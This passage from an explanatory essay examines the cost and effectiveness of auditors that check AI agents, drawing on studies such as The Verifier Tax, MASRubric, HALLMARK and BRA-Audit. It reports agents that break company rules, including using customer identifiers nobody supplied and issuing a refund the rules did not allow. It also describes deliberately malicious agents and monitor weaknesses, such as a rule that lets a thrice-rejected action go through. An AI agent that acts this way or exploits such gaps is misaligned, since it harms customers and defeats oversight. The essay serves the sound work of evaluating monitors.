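*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured blocked steps and safe completions in the same experiment. Its agents served simulated customers of an airline and a shop in τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline benchmark that Hong and colleagues used. A task succeeded if the company's records ended in the right state. It succeeded safely if the agent had also checked the customer's identity, got confirmation before making irreversible changes, and used only details that came from the customer or the records. A script checked every run for violations.

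The experiment compared three designs. In the first, an agent acted without any check. The second added a planner and an auditor, which the paper calls a verifier. The third also gave the auditor the company's rules, which the agent already had in all three designs. Sah and colleagues used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with the same model playing every role within a run. They ran each of the 165 tasks three times for every combination of design and model, for a total of 2,970 runs.

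| Model and tasks | Success, no auditor | Safe success, no auditor | Success, auditor with rules | Safe success, auditor with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The auditor intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking proposals, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in nearly every setting. The highest rate was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with an auditor that had not received the rules.

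Adding an auditor hardly changed overall success, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that blocking made the agents useless. Safe success was already close to zero without an auditor, and the auditor failed to turn unsafe successes into safe ones.

The 94% figure applies to GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks and is calculated over individual proposals. A single missed violation makes the whole run unsafe, so many runs can be unsafe even when the auditor blocks most violations. But independent misses at a 6% rate can't explain a safe success rate this low. GPT-OSS-20B had at most 15 turns per run. Even if it had proposed one violation in every turn, about 40% of the runs would have stayed clean (0.94¹⁵), whereas fewer than 3% of the successful shop runs were clean.

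The auditor must therefore have repeatedly missed one kind of violation. By far the most common violation in the shop was using identifying details that nobody had supplied. The auditor's instructions told it to approve every search for a customer's details, so it had little reason to check where the search terms came from. It also ran on the same model as the agent, which may have led it to accept the same shortcuts. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing this part of the audit with code that rejects any identifier missing from earlier messages and records.

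The auditor did help in some runs. In one, a customer wanted a full refund for a ticket that didn't qualify, and the agent was about to issue it. The auditor blocked the refund and cited the rule. The agent then explained the rule to the customer, held to it when the customer objected, and passed the case to a person. The benchmark counted the run as a success even though the agent had declined the request.

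The "tax" in the paper's title is the extra computation. The audited designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent alone and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the model. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 tokens per run to 90,100 with the rule-based auditor. For GLM-4-9B, 5% of airline runs used at least 335,000 tokens. Part of the increase comes from the planner, which the designs added along with the auditor.

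### What happened after a block

Agents rarely completed a task after the auditor blocked one of their proposals. Sah and colleagues report that recovery rates ranged from about 21% on airline tasks to near zero on shop tasks. They attribute the failures to agents being unable to find a permitted alternative. Many agents stalled or repeated themselves until they ran out of turns.

Some of these rates are based on very few cases. After a rejection on safety grounds, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 8 of 25 airline tasks and none of 3 shop tasks. "Recovery" also includes any completed task, even if the agent broke another rule while doing it.

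Across all the audited runs, agents succeeded 21.3% of the time when they met neither a rejection nor a technical error, and 18.7% of the time when they met only rejections. They failed about four tasks in five whether or not the auditor intervened. The success rate was lower in runs with only technical errors, such as a badly formed tool call (13.1%), and lowest in runs with both rejections and technical errors (7.7%).

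The agent could try three times in each turn, and if the auditor rejected all three proposals, the system carried out the last one anyway. This rule could have undermined the auditor, but Sah and colleagues used it to keep the conversation moving, and their script still counted any resulting violation. In a real company, the same rule would let an agent make a forbidden change by proposing it three times.

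The rule had little effect on these results because it applied in only 28 runs, fewer than 1.5% of those with an auditor. Only one of the 28 succeeded. When Sah and colleagues counted all 28 as failures, the success rate changed in just one setting, by 0.3 percentage points. More attempts would probably not have helped, because the auditor gave the same reason for all three rejections. An agent stuck like this should stop or call a person, especially before an irreversible action.

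### Would stronger models change the result?

Stronger models would almost certainly complete more tasks safely. GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B are small, and they failed most tasks even without interference. With Hong and colleagues' coded checks, GPT-5 completed 70% of tasks on the newer version of the airline benchmark without breaking an enforceable rule. The two studies used different tasks and counted different violations, so the gap between 5% and 70% doesn't measure progress. Still, the 70% result makes it hard to defend a general claim that blocking can't produce safe completions.

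Sah and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's limit on the shop tasks in steps from 10 turns to 80. Success stopped improving at 30 turns, and safe success stayed near zero. This also suggests that the small models were limited by their ability rather than by the number of turns.

In medicine, however, even a stronger model can make potentially unsafe decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced system in Chen and colleagues' tests, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the hospital runs. Of those runs, 35.2% still included a potentially unsafe decision, compared with 55.2% for all the systems together. Clinical cases also have no complete set of rules that code could enforce, so better tool use alone won't eliminate these decisions.

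*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on controlling agents, repeats the result from *The Verifier Tax* as a general warning and calls it the most consequential finding among them. The review also notes that the result comes from a single study and needs independent replication. A replication could change one role at a time, first pairing a strong agent with the original auditor and then a weak agent with a strong auditor. If only the strong agent improved safe success, the problem would be recovering from a block. If the strong auditor also improved it, violations the original auditor missed would be part of the cause.

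## What does auditing cost, and where is it worth paying for?

The cost of an audited output includes generating it, auditing it and dealing with the auditor's objections. Let *G* be the cost of generating one output, *a* the share of outputs that the auditor checks, *A* the cost of one audit, *q* the share of all outputs that the auditor flags, and *R* the cost of revising one. With a single round of revision,

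cost per output = *G* + *aA* + *q*(*R* + *A*).

The second *A* is there because the auditor also reads the revised version. Each further round adds the last term again for outputs still flagged. If a person reads every flagged output, the cost of their time also goes inside the brackets.

In an invented example, generating or revising an output costs 10 cents and auditing it costs 4 cents. The auditor checks every output and flags 26%, which are revised and audited once more. Each output then costs an average of 10 + 4 + 0.26 × 14, or about 18 cents, instead of 10 cents without auditing. If a person paid $40 an hour also spends three minutes on each flagged output, that adds $2 per flag, or an average of 52 cents per output, which is about three times the cost of all the tokens.

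### Rare errors cost more to catch

An auditor costs more per error found when the generator makes fewer errors. The table shows this for 1,000 outputs at the prices above, checked by an auditor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | 20% of outputs faulty | 2% of outputs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
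| Precision | 69% | 16% |
| Added cost of tokens | $76 | $56 |
| Time spent reading flagged outputs | 13 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Total added cost per faulty output caught | $3.30 | $16 |

Auditing the better generator costs about half as much in total but finds only a tenth as many errors. That audit is worth paying for if an undetected error would cost more than $16 on average. A wrong cell label that leads a laboratory to study the wrong cells for a week easily costs more than that, but a slightly broad name for a gene set in a first draft may not.

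The true threshold is higher because the generator may not fix every error the auditor catches. If it fixes three-quarters of them, each fixed error costs about $21. False alarms can also cause the generator to make correct outputs worse, and the table doesn't include that harm.

### What 125 million extra tokens bought

*MASRubric* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of its auditor's token use. In the main test, several agents discuss a maths problem, and an auditor built on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, reads each message before the other agents see it. The auditor selects up to five relevant criteria from a bank of 2,000, each describing a mistake from an earlier failed run, and checks the message against each one separately. A message that passes at least 60% of these checks goes to the other agents. Otherwise, the agent that wrote it revises it up to three times,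 and if it still fails, the system withholds it.

| | Without auditing | With MASRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used by the agents | 76.43 million | 99.03 million |
| Tokens used by the auditor | none | 102.19 million |
| Total | 76.43 million | 201.22 million |
| Average accuracy on nine tests | 50.86% | 53.69% |

Auditing multiplied token use by 2.63, near the top of the 2.0 to 2.8 range in *The Verifier Tax*. The auditor used 82% of the extra tokens, while revisions and the longer messages they produced used the other 18%. Revisions added so little because 83% of messages passed their first audit, so most of the extra spending went on audits that led to no changes.

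The accuracy gain of 2.83 percentage points is a simple average over nine tests, so small tests count as much as large ones. Three more correct answers on a test of 40 problems and two more on a test of 30 account for over half of the gain. Across all 3,048 problems, the published percentages imply 2,268 correct answers with auditing and 2,223 without, a gain of 45 answers or 1.5 percentage points. Each additional correct answer took about 2.8 million tokens, while the unaudited system used about 25,000 tokens per problem.

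For a developer, the breakdown of those 45 answers by test is more useful than the average. OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, supplied 29 of them. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, makes up 43% of all the problems, and accuracy on it was exactly the same with and without auditing. On GSM8K, 94% of messages passed their first audit, compared with 53% on the hardest test. A developer who knew which problems were easy could have skipped auditing them without losing accuracy.

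The study also tested cheaper and more expensive ways to improve the same agents:

| Method | Tokens compared with no intervention | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Voting that stops once one answer is clearly ahead | 0.91 times | +0.45 points |
| Auditing against one general criterion | 2.12 times | +1.49 points |
| Auditing with the bank of criteria | 2.63 times | +2.83 points |
| Asking each agent to review its own work | 2.76 times | −1.97 points |

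The small tests distort these averages too, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, self-review was the most expensive method and the only one that lowered accuracy. Voting cost less than running the agents without auditing because it ended some discussions early.

A larger model, Qwen3-14B, gained about as much from the same criteria, with 41 more correct answers. These problems all have a single correct answer, which biological interpretations rarely have, so the cost per corrected answer could be very different in biology.

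### Paying only for disagreements

An auditor can also save tokens by reading less. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tried this with groups of agents that each write out a solution to the same problem. Their system, AgentAuditor, splits the solutions into steps and merges steps with the same meaning to form a tree. Wherever the tree branches, the auditor receives the shared steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the branch with the better reasoning.

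AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per problem, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read every solution in full and 2,046 for a model that solved the problem again. AgentAuditor also raised average accuracy across four multi-agent systems by about 3 percentage points over a majority vote, while the full-text judge was about as accurate as the vote or slightly less so.

The savings apply only to the final choice between solutions. The agents still write those solutions, which costs the same whichever auditor reads them. Yang and colleagues also trained their auditor not to favour the majority, which adds a fixed cost and may explain as much of the higher accuracy as the shorter reading does.

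Whether this auditor helps depends on how often the majority is wrong. On GSM8K, it picked the correct answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, and it kept the correct answer in 97% of the cases where the majority was right. At those rates, it improves on voting if the majority is wrong in more than about 4% of the cases where at least one agent is right. Stronger agents made fewer mistakes for it to correct, so its gains on GSM8K were 3.3 to 4.1 percentage points with a small Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 with a stronger Qwen model.

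If all the agents make the same mistake, the tree has no branch at that step and the auditor reads nothing there.

### Rules and models on the same references

A rule-based program and a language model can each do the whole job of checking citations, so their price and accuracy can be compared directly. *HALLMARK* tested both on 1,119 references, a little over half of which had faults such as invented papers, wrong authors or altered titles. The rule-based program, bibtex-updater, looks up each reference in bibliographic databases and compares the details. The last column of the table gives the precision if only 2% of references were faulty, a rate the paper considers realistic for a conference.

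| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Typical time per reference | Estimated price per 1,000 | Precision at 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5% | not recorded | $0 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 10% | 1.1 s | $0.38 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 2.4 s | $5.00 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 7.3 s | $3.00 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 2.0 s | $1.55 | 4% |
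| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 62% | 19.1 s | at least $0.51 | 3% |

The prices are estimates from list prices and an assumed number of tokens. Even if they are off severalfold, they are small compared with the cost of having a person check the flags. Assume each flag takes two minutes to check and 2% of 1,000 references are faulty. Opus would cost $5 and raise 169 flags, which take 5.6 hours to check. The rule-based program would raise 66 flags, which take 2.2 hours. A cheap model can be the most expensive choice if it flags too many references. Four small Qwen models each flagged more than 95% of the references, so a person would have had to check nearly all of them.

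The comparison favours the rules because the same team developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so *HALLMARK* treats the tool's scores as an upper limit. On 341 references that ChatGPT wrote for an unrelated study, bibtex-updater detected 93% of the faulty ones, with a false-alarm rate of 8%, while Sonnet detected 87%, with a rate of 6%. The rules were still cheaper there, but they no longer raised fewer false alarms.

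When GPT-5.1 could make up to five database lookups per reference, it detected 97% of the faults, but its estimated price rose to $5.61 per 1,000 references and its false-alarm rate rose to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though each database lacks many real papers.

The team then applied fixed rules to the results from three databases. Flagging any reference missing from at least one database gave a false-alarm rate of 73%. Flagging only those missing from all three cut that rate to 5%, but detection fell from 84% to 25%, because an altered reference to a real paper still matches a database record. To catch these altered references, a program must also compare the authors, title and venue with the record it finds, as bibtex-updater does. Such changes to the decision rule use no extra tokens and can affect the total cost more than the choice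 of model does.

### When a rule becomes cheaper than a model

A rule costs money before it checks anything, because someone has to write and test it. If writing it costs *F*, maintaining it costs *M* per month, and the rule saves *S* on each output compared with a model, then it breaks even after *t* months when the number of outputs reaches

*N* = (*F* + *Mt*) / *S*.

Suppose a rule takes five hours of work at $60 an hour and replaces a model audit that costs 4 cents per output. Ignoring maintenance, the rule pays for itself after 7,500 outputs. If maintenance costs $40 a month, the savings on the first 1,000 outputs each month only cover that. A laboratory that produces 3,000 outputs a month would break even in just under four months, while one that produces 800 never would.

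A rule often saves less than the full price of an audit. If a model still has to read the output to answer other questions, the rule removes only one question from a long prompt and might save a tenth of a cent per output. The rule above would then need 300,000 outputs to break even. It could still be worthwhile for its accuracy or repeatability.

Maintenance adds to the cost of auditing. OpenAlex, one of the databases used in *HALLMARK*, began requiring an access key in early 2026, and lookups without a key stopped working. Another, Semantic Scholar, rejected the team's key during the tests. A checker that treats a failed lookup as "no record found" will raise many false alarms during such an outage.

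Model auditors need maintenance too. Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on the same references rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September. The team, which reached the model through an outside service, attributes such changes to drift in what that service provides. A developer who measured the auditor only in May would have expected about half as many false alarms as it raised in September. Rerunning a test set every month costs little, but someone has to keep the set up to date and read the results.

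Building MASRubric's bank of criteria took about 110 million tokens, mostly to run the agents on thousands of practice problems and collect their failures. That is 36,000 tokens per problem when spread over the 3,048 test problems, and it would be less than 4,000 if spread over 30,000. But the auditor also needs a model to apply the criteria, which takes about 41,000 extra tokens per problem however many problems there are.

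### How long does a verdict take?

Latency, the time a user or another agent waits for a verdict, depends on how the developer arranges the checks.

| Arrangement | Added wait | Effect on tokens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | The sum of all the checks | Later checks can skip outputs that have already failed | Long delays |
| In parallel | The slowest check | Every check runs on every output | Paying to audit outputs that a simple rule would have rejected |
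| After release | None | The same as either of the others | Someone may already have acted on a faulty output |

A scientific paper might have 50 references. Sonnet typically takes 7.3 seconds to check one, so checking them one after another would take about six minutes. Checking them all at once would take little longer than the slowest of the 50 calls, which would almost certainly take more than 9.2 seconds, since one call in ten did.

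The more checks run in parallel, the more likely it is that a slow call will delay the verdict. Llama 4 Maverick typically answered in 4.5 seconds, but one call in ten took 20 seconds or more. If five independent checks run at once and each has a 10% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

A model's price does not reliably indicate its speed. DeepSeek-R1 was among the cheaper models in *HALLMARK* but the slowest, because it reasons at length before answering. Opus was the most expensive of the models without database access and one of the faster ones. These times include queues and repeated requests at the provider, so another developer may see quite different times.

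A block-and-revise loop can't run its rounds in parallel, because each audit needs the latest revision. If generation takes 30 seconds and an audit takes 7, a first audit and three rounds of revision add almost two minutes. That delay is acceptable in an overnight analysis but not in a conversation with a customer. The checks in Agent-as-a-Verifier, which took tens of minutes per run, would also suit only the overnight analysis.

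Auditing after release makes sense when someone can still undo the output. A laboratory can correct a cell label in a draft later, but a hospital can't take back a drug that a patient has already received. In intermediate cases, an analysis can continue while the audit runs, and the system can discard the later steps if the output fails the audit. This saves time on sound outputs but wastes computation on flagged ones, so it works best when the auditor flags few outputs.

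### Placing a limited number of audits

A developer who can't audit every step can use a fixed budget to audit the steps on which most of the later work depends. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses those steps while several agents work together. The developer sets what share of the possible points the system audits. In the last round, the system always audits the final result and counts that audit towards the budget.

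BRA-Audit gives each agent's output a weight:

weight = rounds since the agent's last audit × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on this one).

It then looks for the audit points that remove the most unchecked weight from later steps. Suppose a single-cell analysis consists of filtering, batch correction, clustering, labelling and comparison, in that order, and each agent was last audited one round ago. The weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. An audit after batch correction removes the combined weight of filtering and batch correction (5 + 4 = 9) from each of the three later steps, for a gain of 27. The gain is 20 after filtering, 24 after clustering and 14 after labelling, so the best place for a single audit is after batch correction. BRA-Audit recalculates the gains after each choice, because one audit makes another nearby less useful.

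Audit points also limit rework, because after a failed audit the system has to redo only the work since the previous successful audit points. This lowers *R* in the cost formula. An auditor that checks only at the end may have to send the whole analysis back.

The main test used AgentsNet, a benchmark in which agents solve coordination problems such as agreeing on a value or electing a leader. Some of the agents deliberately gave false information. Scores run from 0 to 1.

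| Condition | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious agents, no auditing | 0.816 | 26,700 |
| Malicious agents, no auditing | 0.441 | 39,500 |
| Malicious agents, BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 54,500 |
| Malicious agents, PeerGuard, which checks agents in every round | 0.836 | 65,800 |
| Malicious agents, repeated debate | 0.866 | 76,100 |

BRA-Audit used 15,000 extra tokens and raised the score by 0.38. PeerGuard used 11,300 more tokens than BRA-Audit and scored 0.015 higher. BRA-Audit therefore gave most of the benefit in this test, although the two systems that used more tokens scored higher.

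The test had malicious agents in every audited run, which makes auditing look more worthwhile than it would be in a system that rarely fails. The weights also don't account for how likely a step is to be wrong or how much harm an error would do. In biology, labelling may need an audit more than filtering does, even though fewer steps depend on it. A developer could multiply each weight by an estimated error rate, but BRA-Audit doesn't do this.

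Selecting outputs by risk can also improve precision. In the example of 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, suppose a simple rule selects 200 outputs that contain 15 of the errors. Auditing only these would catch about 14 errors and raise about 19 false alarms, so precision would be 42%, compared with 16% from auditing everything. It would also cut first audits by 80%, but miss about four more errors. Choosing the 200 at random would cut first audits by the same amount but catch only about four errors.

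### Code first, people last

When a failed check stops an output, the order of the checks affects the bill. Suppose one check costs *x* and stops a share *u* of outputs, while another costs *y* and stops a share *v*. If they fail independently, running the *x* check first costs *x* + (1 − *u*)*y* per output, and running the *y* check first costs *y* + (1 − *v*)*x*. Starting with *x* is cheaper if

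*u*/*x* > *v*/*y*.

The best first check is therefore the one that stops the most outputs per dollar. The order is usually code, then a database lookup, then a model, then a person. A rule like Agent-C's login check costs almost nothing to run, so it can go first even if it rarely stops anything. For the fibroblast label, a biologist would see only the cases that the cheaper checks left unclear.

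*HALLMARK* shows how much the order of checks can matter. When bibtex-updater ran first, it settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Sonnet, which could search databases. Together they detected 99% of the faults with a false-alarm rate of 4%. When Sonnet handled every reference and chose when to use bibtex-updater, it also detected 99%, but its false-alarm rate was 43%. That version cost an estimated $13.25 per 1,000 references. Sending only 21% of them to Sonnet would cost about $2.80 if those references cost no more than average to check.

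These figures are again an upper limit, since they depend on the team's own rule-based program. Sonnet also left 84 of the 237 references undecided, which are counted as flagged in the scores. A conference would have to pay someone to check those references.

Running checks in order from code to person saves money only if each check makes only the decisions it is suited to make. A cheap check can safely reject an output early if its rejections are reliable, but letting it approve one is riskier. If the audit ended when an output passed LICT's marker rule, the model and the biologist would never see pericytes mislabeled as fibroblasts, which can pass that rule.

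The budget also has to cover having experts read a random sample of the outputs the auditor approved. Confidence scores can't replace this reading, since two of the models in *HALLMARK* reported a median confidence of 95% whether their verdicts were right or wrong.

Some questions should be settled before the generator starts work. In the hypothetical single-cell case from Ang and colleagues, a few lines of code could have shown from the sample list that disease and batch were impossible to separate, saving the laboratory the cost of both the analysis and the audit. A person may also need to check first when an action is irreversible or the criteria are unclear, even though human time costs the most.

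### Would cheaper tokens solve the problem?

Lower token prices would make many audits affordable that aren't today. MASRubric's extra 125 million tokens would matter much less at a tenth of the price. But with cheaper models, a new rule would have to check more outputs before it paid for itself. If the price of a model audit fell from 4 cents to 0.4 cents, the $300 rule would break even after 75,000 outputs instead of 7,500.

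Cheaper tokens would not reduce the cost of reading false alarms. In the example with 2% faulty outputs, tokens account for $56 of the $288 that auditing adds. If tokens were free, each error caught would still cost about $13. Cheaper tokens may also lead people to generate more outputs, which would give reviewers more flags to read.

Better generators make an auditor's precision harder to maintain. When the share of faulty outputs falls from 20% to 2%, an auditor that still catches 90% of them must cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.8% to keep its precision at 69%. Newer auditors may reach that rate, but a lower price per token doesn't reduce false alarms.

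A developer could spend some of the savings on a second audit of only the flagged outputs. In the same example, the first auditor raises 116 flags. If the second had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 16 real errors and 10 false alarms. A person would then read 26 outputs instead of 116, but would miss about two more errors. The extra audits would cost under $5 and save about $180 of the person's time.

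That estimate is probably too optimistic, because auditors share false alarms as well as missed errors, and combining judges brought only small gains in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests. In *HALLMARK*, two models from different companies gave the same wrong verdict on 274 of the 1,119 references, and most of those verdicts were false alarms. Before paying for a second auditor, a developer should measure how many of the first auditor's false alarms the second would repeat.
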